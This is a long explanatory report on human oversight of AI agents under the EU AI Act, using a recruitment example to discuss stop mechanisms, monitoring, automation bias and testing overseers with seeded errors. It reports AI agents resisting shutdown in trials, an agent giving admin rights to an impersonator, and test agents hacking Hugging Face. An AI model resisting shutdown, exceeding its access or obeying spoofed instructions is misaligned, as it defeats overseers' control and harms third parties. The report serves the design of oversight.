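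The stop may also be incomplete, because an agent is more than a model. The model produces an instruction, such as a request to send an email, and a separate program carries it out using the accounts and tools available to it. Perez identifies six places where somebody could interrupt this arrangement, none of which is sufficient alone:

- If the provider stops the model from producing output, the program may still carry out earlier instructions.
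- If the deployer cuts off one tool, the program may retry or use another.
- If somebody shuts down the program's server, the program can start again elsewhere.
- If the provider stops the model's servers from answering, the program keeps running with requests already under way.
- If somebody withholds the processors, the model cannot run on them, but existing law offers no way to do this to a running system.
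- If somebody cuts the power, the logs may be lost, and the agent's effects on other systems remain.

The employer probably controls the agent's access to tools but not the model, so its best first step may be to withdraw the agent's passwords and digital keys for email and the applicant database. This works whatever the model produces. Staff should then cancel queued messages, shut down the program and check every connected system for activity. No law that Perez examined specifies the order in which to stop an agent or what to preserve at each step.

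Instructing an agent to allow shutdown is a poor substitute for a working stop mechanism. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials that Schlatter and colleagues ran on 13 models. Some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when the instructions told them to allow shutdown. Those situations were artificial. In a benchmark of more realistic scenarios, models resisted shutdown in about 16% of them. Neither figure measures how often models resist shutdown in ordinary use. Agents can also obey too readily. One deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The stop should therefore work without the agent's cooperation, and the software should check who is giving the order.

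### Approvals, limits, pauses and monitoring

An employer has four main ways to oversee such an agent. The table applies each of them to the example.

| Approach | Illustrative effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | 1,800 approvals an hour, which at ten seconds each would occupy five people without a break | The agent saves little work, and people may approve without looking |
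| The employer sets limits in advance | The agent has no permission to send rejections, so none of the 45 actions can be one | Permitted actions can add up to harm |
| Software pauses the agent automatically | The agent stops before its 21st email of the hour, even if nobody is watching | Work waits for a person, and a badly chosen trigger may never fire |
| Software monitors sequences of actions | An alert appears when several harmless-looking steps form a suspicious pattern | The overseer still needs 90 seconds |

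Approving each action gives people the most direct control, but it is impractical at the speed agents work. Approval fatigue, a form of automation bias, also weakens that control. Some products let the user take over instead. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, whose users could take control by hovering over its virtual browser. This suits someone following one task on screen, but not someone responsible for ten agents.

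A more selective version reserves approval for actions with serious consequences. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, argues that software should permit each consequential action, deny it or send it to a person, and record the reason. Its author promotes a tool that does this, and the post does not speak for the Commission. He gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each action may look harmless, but together they could remove a company's records. A commenter, Remy Wehrung, replies that the more basic question is why anybody granted the agent all three permissions. Both have a point. The employer should not let a scheduling agent delete applications, but if an agent needs broad permissions, checking its actions as they happen may catch misuse that nobody foresaw.

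Limits work best when they cover actions as well as data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control from "action control", which governs what a system may do at the moment it acts. The recruitment agent needs an applicant's email address to arrange an interview, but that doesn't justify letting it use the address to send a rejection. Software outside the agent has to enforce the limit, because the agent may not follow a limit that is only an instruction.

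An automatic pause removes the 90-second delay because the software stops the agent without waiting for a person. The designers still have to choose where to pause. If the agent stops after telling an applicant their interview time but before adding it to the interviewer's calendar, nobody will be expecting the applicant. The software should therefore finish or cancel such linked steps together, unless finishing them would do more harm.

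Monitoring sequences of actions can reveal problems that checking each action separately would miss. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred. For the recruitment agent, 3.7 steps take about seven seconds. An overseer who needs 90 seconds to intervene would stop the agent about 41 actions after the violation. The warning is therefore useful only if it automatically pauses the agent and the overseer then decides whether it may continue. The employer would also need to know how many false alarms the monitor raises, since each one stops legitimate work.

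The four approaches therefore work better together. The employer might give the agent no power to reject applicants, let it book interviews by itself, pause it when it sends unusually many messages, and have a person approve before it withdraws an invitation.

### The case for anticipatory oversight

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that such choices, made before the agent acts, are themselves a form of human oversight. Reviewing each action removes the autonomy for which people bought the agent, but reviewing only overall patterns may reveal harm too late. The paper therefore argues that some oversight has to move to before the agent acts, when people set its terms, and some to afterwards, when they inspect the results and revise those terms.

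In one example, an agent manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines some meetings because the diary is full and others because the request came late. Over a week, most of the refusals fall on students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, so the research leader could have prevented the pattern only by telling the agent beforehand that supervising students matters to her, or by limiting how many such requests it could decline.

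Baum and colleagues call this set of terms a "normative agenda". It covers the purposes of the task, the limits of the agent's authority, the considerations it should weigh, and the conditions under which it must hand a decision to a person. The recruitment agent, for example, might have to hand over any case in which an applicant asks for an adjustment because of a disability. The agenda also needs mechanisms that make the agent follow it. Some are part of the agent's training and design, and others, such as restricted permissions and automatic pauses, are outside the agent.

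The paper sets three requirements for the system. It must be able to represent the agenda as reasons and not only as fixed rules (articulability), people must be able to compare what the agent did with the agenda (inspectability), and their revisions must change what the agent does next (modifiability). The paper maps these onto Article 14(4) of the Act. Inspectability helps people monitor the system (point (a)), and articulability helps them interpret its output (point (c)). Modifiability, together with limits and pauses, helps them override and stop it (points (d) and (e)).

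The fit is reasonable but incomplete. Point (d) concerns a decision "in any particular situation", and revising the agenda on Friday is too late for an applicant whom the agent is about to reject on Tuesday. The mapping also leaves out point (b), on automation bias, although people who inspect long records of an agent's work may well come to trust it too much. Baum and colleagues present advance limits and intervention as complementary, with the agenda determining when the agent must call a person. Read this way, anticipatory oversight can help satisfy Article 14, but the provider still has to build a working override and stop.

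It is less clear who should write the agenda. Article 14 binds providers, but the employer, as the deployer, knows its own purposes and applicants. The paper suggests that writing the agenda could be part of the deployer's duties under Article 26, if the provider has built a system that can follow it. It leaves open whether writing an agenda might count as substantially modifying the system, which would make the deployer its provider under Article 25. An employer would want to know this before rewriting the limits that came with the agent.

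Another objection is that an agenda could become a new kind of written commitment. A company could keep impressive records of its limits and inspections while the agent acted largely unchecked. Baum and colleagues concede that their requirements make this illusion of control easier to identify but do not prevent it. They also concede that the method takes regular time and attention, and that a person without support will fail at it even if the system is sound.

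In their view, the person who sets the agenda must answer for harm within the scope of that role, even if the person did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the particular event, because there was an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answering for harm here means owing an explanation without necessarily deserving blame, so the position is compatible with Sterz and colleagues' stricter conditions for moral responsibility.

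The paper makes a philosophical argument and does not test whether anticipatory oversight reduces harm. It suggests that current agents do not yet meet its three requirements in any demanding sense, and concludes that organisations should defer high-risk uses that need this form of oversight until agents meet them. According to the paper, whether Article 14 requires the same deferral depends on the case.

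### When several agents work together

An employer might divide recruitment among several agents: one extracts facts from CVs, another ranks the applicants, and a third writes to them and books interviews. The European Commission's draft guidelines would assess these agents as a whole, even though the third might look like harmless scheduling software on its own. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, the draft extends its rule on split systems to interconnected agents that coordinate linked actions serving a high-risk purpose.

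If the agents form one high-risk system, Article 14 applies to the whole system. An overseer who halts the ranking agent must then also be able to stop the third agent from sending rejections based on the rankings it already has.

Stopping the whole system is harder when different companies supply the agents. Perez observes that the Act mostly has the parties notify one another in a chain, in which a deployer informs a provider or an authority, and a provider informs others. No one in that chain has to confirm that every part of the system has stopped. A company that puts its own name on somebody else's system can also take on the provider's duties without gaining control of the underlying model. The employer should therefore agree in advance with each supplier who stops which parts, how quickly, and who checks that they have stopped.

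### When the operator does not know that its agents are acting

The 90-second calculation assumes that an alert reaches someone who knows which system to stop. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI discovered only on 20 July, a week after it ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

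Other accounts give different intervals. Perez says OpenAI discovered the intrusion four days after Hugging Face detected and stopped it, which fits the other dates only if the four days are counted from Hugging Face's public disclosure on 16 July. The research organisation METR found that roughly 700 agents took part over six days, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If those six days ended on 13 July, OpenAI discovered the intrusion about 12 days after the first action.

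OpenAI could have noticed signs of trouble earlier. Its report describes unexpected activity by its agents in May and an outage they caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and its partner Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July. METR's analysis therefore cannot establish how serious the earlier signs were.

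According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the delay ended when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it found that Hugging Face had already taken the protective step OpenAI was about to request. Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it did not know whose agents these were and so could not ask their operator to halt them. At an illustrative rate of one action every two seconds (not the rate of OpenAI's agents), a single agent would take about 300,000 actions in a week. With a delay that long, reducing the time an overseer needs to press a stop button from 90 seconds to 30 would make little difference.

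Article 14 would almost certainly not have applied to these agents. The high-risk duties had not begun to apply in July 2026, and they cover only systems with a high-risk purpose or role. Testing a model's hacking ability does not in itself give it such a purpose or role. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. Other parts of the Act may be relevant to companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. Perez notes that the voluntary code of practice for such models treats humans losing the ability to direct or shut them down as a systemic risk.

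The exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. If the software company tries out its recruitment agent on real applicants before release, Article 60 requires that qualified people effectively oversee the trial and that the agent's predictions, recommendations and decisions can be reversed and disregarded.

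## Preparing the people who oversee

A working stop control is useless if the overseer no longer looks at the screen. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. An error of omission occurs when an overseer fails to act because the system gave no alert. In the recruitment example, the overseer might never open a garbled CV because the tool did not flag it. An error of commission occurs when an overseer follows wrong advice despite available evidence against it, such as by confirming a rejection for lack of a driving licence when the CV lists one.

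### Why people stop checking a reliable system

People can develop automation bias without being lazy. Attention is limited, and it makes sense to give less of it to something that seldom goes wrong, so complacency of this kind grows as the system gets better. Suppose, for illustration, that an overseer takes four minutes over each application. If the tool is wrong 5% of the time, the overseer sees an error about every 80 minutes. If the tool improves and is wrong only 0.5% of the time, the overseer reads about 200 applications between errors, which takes about 13 hours. Few people would read the 200th application as closely as the first after 13 hours in which checking had changed nothing.

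Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection. Overseers look for cues that something is wrong and intervene once they have enough evidence. If they demand too much evidence, they miss errors, and if they demand too little, they reverse correct outputs. The balance between these two mistakes depends on how often the system is wrong. The table uses illustrative figures for an overseer who reverses 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones.

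| Per 1,000 recommendations | Tool wrong 5% of the time | Tool wrong 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 5 |
| Errors the overseer reverses | 35 | 3.5 |
| Correct recommendations the overseer reverses | 95 | 99.5 |
| Share of reversals that are right | 27% | 3% |

The overseer is equally skilled in both columns. With the better tool, about 97 of every 100 reversals are mistakes, so an overseer who gets feedback will sensibly learn to intervene less. Intervening less protects the correct recommendations, but the overseer also misses more of the few errors that remain.

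Automating part of a task can make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate, an old finding from automation research that Green (2021) recalls in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Recruiters who have stopped comparing applications by hand may therefore be least prepared for the cases still left to them, the unusual ones that the tool handles worst.

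### What the experiments found

Most of the evidence on these mechanisms predates 2025, so it is a dated guide to current AI systems, though human attention has presumably changed less than the software. Linda Skitka and colleagues' 1999 work on automated aids is an early source for the distinction between errors of omission and errors of commission. Green cites it to support the claim that automation may replace some errors with others instead of reducing the total.

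In 2019, Green and Yiling Chen studied how people use pretrial risk scores, which help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Algorithmic advice can improve people's predictions, but participants judged the algorithm's accuracy poorly and usually departed from its advice in the wrong cases. They also used the advice in racially biased ways.

Professionals have made both kinds of mistake at work. London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often departed from risk scores, typically to detain people whom the tool recommended for release. These departures were often harsher for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

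The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues mentioned earlier, which covered over a hundred studies, found losses where the AI outperformed the humans. *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, reports that it also found gains where the AI did not outperform them. These are averages over very different tasks, but they suggest that a reviewer who used to help may start to do harm when the software company improves its tool, even if the employer's procedure stays the same.

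In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment much closer to the employer's situation, with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers in a timed task or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

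About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair model showed no such preference, and those who used the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also shifted choices against Italian applicants. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one.

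Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. People often ignored the advice, but it still reversed the direction of gender discrimination. This is a problem for oversight because overseers can disagree with a tool on many individual cases and still pass on its bias.

Pay may have made this worse, because most participants would have earned more by always following the model, including the discriminatory one. An employer that rewards overseers only for picking good performers could likewise give them a reason to follow a biased tool. The experiment is a limited guide to hiring, since the "job" was adding numbers and the models were simple ones trained on data from 528 people.

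In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people assessed candidates' résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations with help from simulated AI models that preferred candidates of certain races. Participants' decisions reflected the models' bias, according to HRD's trade-press report *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Bias in their decisions fell by 13% when they first took an implicit association test, which is meant to reveal unconscious associations.

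Both recruitment experiments found that biased advice influences people who are free to reject it. Neither measured how well recruiters catch ordinary mistakes made by current language models, such as a plausible summary that leaves out a qualification.

### Green's critique and the moral crumple zone

Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, mostly laws and bills. Some, like Article 22 of the GDPR, restrict only decisions made "solely" by an algorithm. Others emphasize that staff may depart from the algorithm's advice. Seven require human input to be "meaningful", which broadly means that people can disagree with the algorithm, understand it and avoid depending on it.

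Green argues that even the last group requires things that do not help or that people can rarely do. Judges and other officials can already disagree with a system's advice, and they often do so badly. Explanations may increase trust in wrong advice. In studies, automation bias has persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Some official guidance also treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. This puts pressure on people to disagree even without a reason. If the employer in the example required its overseers to reverse 10% of 1,200 recommendations when only 60 were wrong, at least half of the 120 reversals would be mistakes.

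His other objection is that such policies may lead people to accept an algorithm they would otherwise reject as too unreliable, because they believe a human will catch its errors. When the algorithm then causes harm, the blame shifts from the leaders who chose it and designed the process to frontline staff who had little power over either.

Madeleine Clare Elish calls the position of such staff a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the system and the organisation behind it. The Uber test operator of 2018 partly fits this description. She was at fault for looking at her phone, but Uber had given her a task that people are known to do badly and had done too little to keep her attentive.

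The critique is convincing against any policy that appoints a reviewer and treats the problem as solved. With an illustrative 36 seconds per application, the employer's two overseers would be in a moral crumple zone from their first day, liable to be blamed for errors they had little power to prevent. The critique is less convincing as a claim that no arrangement of human oversight can work, because much of the evidence comes from people who had a score, a deadline and little feedback on their decisions.

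### Three replies to the critique

In his 2024 article on human oversight, Johann Laux accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes to "institutionalise distrust" in them. The organisation should expect some overseers to lack competence or have bad incentives, and build in checks on them. He borrows these checks from democratic government, where officials must give reasons, serve limited terms and often decide collectively. The organisation could rotate its overseers and have a second person review some of their decisions.

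Green also wants institutional oversight, but he would apply it earlier. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. A private employer has no equivalent public process, but it can adopt the rule about evidence by testing its overseers on past applications before the tool affects anyone. Laux's checks would help keep the overseers reliable after launch. However, each extra checker adds cost and may lead the others to assume someone else is looking.

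A different reply is that people sometimes do improve on an algorithm's decisions. Green himself mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, makes the same argument about lending. A loan officer can consider facts that the algorithm overlooks, such as that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave or that the applicant owns property to offer as security.

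The HIIG example is an argument rather than a measurement, but it fits the meta-analysis, because a person who knows something the system does not is more likely to improve the result. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed believed they could judge applicants' "soft" qualities better than an AI. They may be right, but an employer should test that belief before relying on it.

The remaining reply is that people would oversee AI more effectively if their work and interfaces were better designed. The research behind this reply has so far mostly been about how overseers experience the work.

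### Choosing and teaching overseers

The employer should first check that a prospective overseer can assess applications well without the tool, because someone who cannot recognise a strong application will not notice when the tool wrongly rejects one. But expertise does not protect against automation bias, as the clinicians in the knee-scan study showed. The employer should therefore also compare each prospective overseer's decisions with and without the tool, and look for the kinds of case in which that person improves on the tool's decisions.

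Overseers also have their own preferences. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, German and Italian professionals preferred applicants of their own nationality. Appointing overseers with varied backgrounds may help, but their preferences will not necessarily cancel out, particularly if only one person reads each application. The employer should calculate how often each overseer reverses rejections for different groups of applicants, as it already does for the tool.

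Awareness of automation bias, which the AI Act asks providers to support, is a weak defence on this evidence, since the professionals who saw discriminatory advice had received a warning about that model. The implicit association test did somewhat better in the résumé experiment, and it is cheap, but the reported effect came immediately after the test, so an employer has no reason to assume it will last for months.

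Training is probably more useful when it covers the particular tool. Overseers could work through 50 past applications that the tool got wrong and learn what the errors have in common, such as foreign diplomas that it treated as no qualification. They also need examples that the tool got right, or they will learn to distrust all its results. The employer should repeat the exercise after an important update, because old errors may have gone and new ones appeared.

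The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's summary of the study, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), recommends that decision-makers get guidelines for overriding, along with data on their own performance and possible biases.

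For the employer, a guideline might be "Reverse a rejection if the CV shows every requirement in the advertisement, whatever the score." This is easier to apply and check than "Use your professional judgement." Such a guideline cannot cover every case, so overseers should also be able to pass doubtful ones to a colleague.

To keep their skills, overseers should regularly assess some applications without the tool. If each application takes four minutes, for example, ten a week would take each overseer 40 minutes. This would also give the employer a few people who could keep recruiting if it had to switch off the tool.

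### Should overseers judge before they see the output?

An overseer who sees "reject, 31 out of 100" before opening a CV may read it in search of reasons to reject. One remedy is to hide the recommendation until the overseer has recorded a decision. Researchers call such steps *cognitive forcing*, and Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 paper that they can reduce over-reliance on AI. This also keeps the overseer's judgement at least partly independent of the system, which is necessary for assessing the system.

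Judging first takes longer, so the overseers review fewer applications. In an illustrative case where errors are spread evenly, two overseers who spend four minutes per application review 180 a day and catch 70% of the errors in them. If judging first takes five minutes, they review only 144 and must catch 87.5% of the errors in those to catch as many as before. If it takes six minutes, they review 120 and catch fewer errors than before even if they miss none. The employer should therefore reserve the method for cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

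Even then, if the software hides recommendations only for applicants whom the tool has rejected, overseers will soon realise that a hidden recommendation means a rejection. The software must also hide recommendations for some applicants whom the tool would advance.

Explanations are a more popular remedy, but the evidence for them is poor. Green cites studies in which explanations did not improve how people used algorithmic predictions, and others in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another study, making a model more transparent made people less able to notice and correct its errors.

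The interface in the Joint Research Centre's experiment showed how the model had graded each characteristic. In the sample screen, two minus signs showed that a woman's gender had counted against her. People could therefore see the discrimination, but the advice still shifted their choices.

An explanation may help more if the overseer can check it against something outside the model. An overseer can check "No forklift licence found on pages 1 and 2" in seconds by reading those pages, whereas "Weak experience" only restates the score in words. This design principle is plausible but not established, so the provider should compare overseers' performance with and without the explanation before including it.

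### What overseers say about the work

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* is based on four workshops with 12 people from psychology and computer science, all of whom had marked student work before. They oversaw an AI grader built on OpenAI's o4-mini model and had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each.

Most participants began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's. They had been instructed to oversee, but one said the layout of the answers had brought back old marking habits. All four groups later judged this inefficient and preferred to check only a subset. Some chose answers with no marks or full marks, where they expected more mistakes. Others looked for students the AI might wrongly fail, and some picked whatever was easy or fun to check. The workshops were a study of experiences and needs, so they cannot show which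 approach caught the most errors.

The kind of error people looked for affected how they felt about the task. One participant looked for answers with too many marks and felt bad about lowering them. Another looked for students at risk of failing unjustly and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Something similar may be true in recruitment, where rescuing wrongly rejected applicants is the more urgent task and probably the more satisfying one.

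Participants then designed their own interfaces. Two groups left out an "accept" button for each test and provided only a button to finish the whole task, so that overseers would not feel obliged to re-mark everything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* gives this as an example of how an interface shapes people's understanding of their role.

The employer could copy this for applicants whom the tool advances. Doing so for rejections would be risky because, without a separate confirmation, an email could go out before anyone has looked at the case. Two groups also gave the AI a friendly character, in one case a dancing penguin. This might make the work more pleasant, but according to the paper, a human-like AI may increase bias.

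Workshops last a few hours, while overseers do the job for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. Besides teaching, the tutors oversaw an AI learning assistant that 159 students used. Each tutor read anonymised conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week. The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

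The tutors found the workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it. But the repetition bothered them, as did the lack of contact with students and not knowing whether their feedback had any effect. Over the weeks they mentioned the task less and less in their meetings.

In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter and save conversations, share them with one another, receive comments on their feedback and message students. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' earlier feedback.

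The tutors most valued the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. Their ratings of mastery rose in seven cases out of eight, but they remained unsure whether their work made a difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface cannot give overseers this sense of impact unless their interventions visibly change the system or help the people it affects. The evidence is limited because the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks and the study did not measure how many errors they found.

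The tutors also contradicted one another, and sometimes themselves. One noticed that his criticism in one conversation conflicted with what he wanted in another. Faas and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an agreed standard for what the assistant should do, and no screen design can provide that standard.

Similarly, before an employer asks overseers to find wrongful rejections, somebody with authority has to decide whether, for instance, five years of relevant work can replace a degree. Otherwise each overseer will decide alone, and applicants will get different answers depending on who reads their CV.

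Tutors were exchanging anonymised conversations over private channels before the sharing feature existed. Overseers who want to discuss a strange CV will probably do the same, so the employer should give them a secure place for it. If overseers can filter for the cases that interest them, nobody may read the dull ones, so software should assign at least part of the queue.

### Workload, and protection for people who override

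The employer's two overseers each spend six hours a day reviewing applications. The evidence on vigilance and repetition suggests that this is too long, though no study described here establishes how long a person can review well. If each person reviewed for only three hours and spent the rest of the day interviewing or talking to hiring managers, the employer would need four people to review the same 180 applications (illustrative). The reviewers would also meet some of the applicants they had advanced, and so learn something about their own judgement.

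Productivity targets can undo all of this preparation. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets may reward people for accepting outputs quickly instead of examining them. Overseers would then risk a worse appraisal whenever they read carefully.

The AI Act requires deployers to give overseers authority, but a written right to override may not be enough to make them use it. The professionals the Joint Research Centre interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, they put the company first. The head of recruitment therefore has to state that correcting the tool is part of the job, and to support the first overseer who reverses a rejection that a hiring manager liked.

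The procedure should also avoid making it easier to agree with the system than to override it, which happens when only overrides require a written reason. The employer could instead ask for a one-line reason for every override and for a random selection of confirmations.

Judging overseers by complaints is also unfair to those who override. Interviewers may complain about a weak applicant whom an overseer advanced, but never about a strong one whom an overseer rejected, so a manager who relies on complaints will come to see the overseer who overrides most often as the least reliable. Before judging anyone's work, the employer should have an independent reader assess a sample of that person's confirmed rejections along with the overrides. If the reader finds a serious mistake, the employer should check how much time and information the overseer had, and only then decide who was at fault.

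## Testing whether overseers catch errors

An employer that has chosen, trained and supported its overseers still does not know how many errors they catch. The direct way to find out is to give them cases with known correct answers and attach a wrong recommendation to some. Each deliberately wrong recommendation is called a *seeded error*.

The EDPS (2025), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, also judges oversight by its effect on outcomes, but an assessment may not test for that effect. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the Act's requirements into activities for verifying compliance. It distinguishes controls, which check processes and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. All seven activities it lists for human agency and oversight are controls, such as confirming that an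 operator can take over at any time.

### A test procedure

The employer first has to decide which errors matter. A score of 62 instead of 58 hardly matters if the tool recommends an interview either way, but a misread diploma may lead the employer to reject a qualified nurse. The head of recruitment might choose four kinds of error: unreadable files, misread foreign diplomas, weak applicants whom the tool advances, and wrongful rejections after a career break. The test needs enough errors of each kind. Suppose it includes 25 of each, and the overseers catch 24, 20, 16 and 10 respectively. They have caught 70 of 100 errors but missed 15 of the 25 wrongful rejections after a career break.

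The employer then needs cases with known answers. Two experienced recruiters could each assess some past applications without seeing the tool's recommendations, and the employer could keep the cases on which they agree. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people notice gender discrimination in decisions about pay rises, which also required known answers. The researchers first taught participants a rule for deciding, from three performance scores, who deserved a rise. Participants then saw many decisions, some of which broke the rule. Because the rule fixed the right answers, the researchers could count both the suspect decisions that participants flagged and the sound ones they flagged by mistake.

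The employer's test likewise has to include correct recommendations. Where possible, the wrong ones should be mistakes the tool has actually made, because invented errors may be too easy to spot.

Overseers should take the test on their normal screen and at their normal pace, including at the end of a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Including more errors than the tool usually makes shortens the test but makes it less like the job. For illustration, at four minutes a case, 1,000 cases would occupy both overseers for about five and a half days. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, the test contains 100 errors. At the tool's usual error rate of 5%, the employer would need 2,000 cases to include as many.

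For each case, the software should record whether the overseer overrode the recommendation, what they decided instead and how long they took. It has to record false overrides, in which an overseer reverses a correct recommendation, as carefully as caught errors. The time matters because overseers who take six minutes per case in the test but have only four at work will probably catch fewer errors there.

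The employer has to rehearse stopping the system in a separate exercise. It can use a copy of the system that sends its emails to a dummy mailbox. Somebody raises an alarm without warning, ideally while the head of recruitment is away, and the employer measures the time from the alarm until the system's last action ends. It should also count the emails that go out after somebody presses the stop button, since rejections may still be queued in the email program.

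The employer should repeat the test after each change to the system, using cases the overseers have not seen before. Small differences between tests are weak evidence of a real change. In a hypothetical example, overseers catch 70 of 100 errors before an update and 60 of 100 after it. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if nothing had changed.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, note that such testing takes considerable resources and expertise in studying people. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests and how far the results apply in other settings. A small employer might therefore run the full test after major changes and a shorter one after minor ones. In an illustrative short test with 20 seeded errors, catching 14 would be compatible with a true catch rate of about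 48% to 85%, so the test would reveal a large drop in the catch rate but not a modest one.

### Testing on a copy or in live use

AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, which the provider builds and the deployer uses to show overseers deliberately wrong outputs, both before release and in training. In AESIA's example, an insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right dose. An official who grants public aid has to do the same when the system proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. Requiring the right correction is a good standard, because a doctor who replaces one wrong dose with another has not helped the patient.

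AESIA wants the mode to be available only in test environments, because in live use it could cause a real error. The test environment should contain data and cases like those in live use, but overseers will usually know that nothing they do there affects anyone.

Airports test screeners during live screening through *threat image projection*, in which software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that airports do this to between 1% and 4% of bags. When a screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was projected. If it was, the screener examines the same bag again without the added image.

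Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected threats, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who detected more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests, so the projected threats measure a relevant skill. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected threats, possibly because some projected images are too easy to spot. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of such images looked unrealistic.

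Live seeding is fairly safe at an airport because the threat exists only on the screen. But screeners who encounter threats only through projection may assume that a bag is harmless once the system shows that it has not added a threat. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the covert tests as well.

A false insulin dose is much more dangerous, because a patient might inject it if the doctor missed the error and the software failed to withdraw it. AESIA's restriction is clearly right in that case. In recruitment, the employer could place a fictitious applicant with a wrong recommendation in the live queue. A missed error would harm nobody, provided the software kept the fictitious case out of interview lists, hiring statistics and the tool's training data. This would go beyond AESIA's non-binding advice, but it seems reasonable once engineers have shown on a copy of the system that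 fictitious cases cannot reach any of these. The employer should not attach a false recommendation to a real applicant, because a single software fault could then cause that person to be rejected.

Scoring individual overseers reliably takes many seeded errors. In the airport data, about 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which required 214 threats on average. If 3% of an overseer's 90 daily cases contained a seeded error, the employer would need about 79 working days to collect 214. These figures are illustrative, and recruitment may need a different number of seeded errors. The employer can measure how well its overseers perform as a group much sooner.

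### Sensitivity and criterion

If the employer looked only at the catch rate, an overseer who reversed every recommendation would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues could not calculate how often airport screeners raised false alarms, because the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, and screeners had rejected many of them for reasons such as too much liquid.

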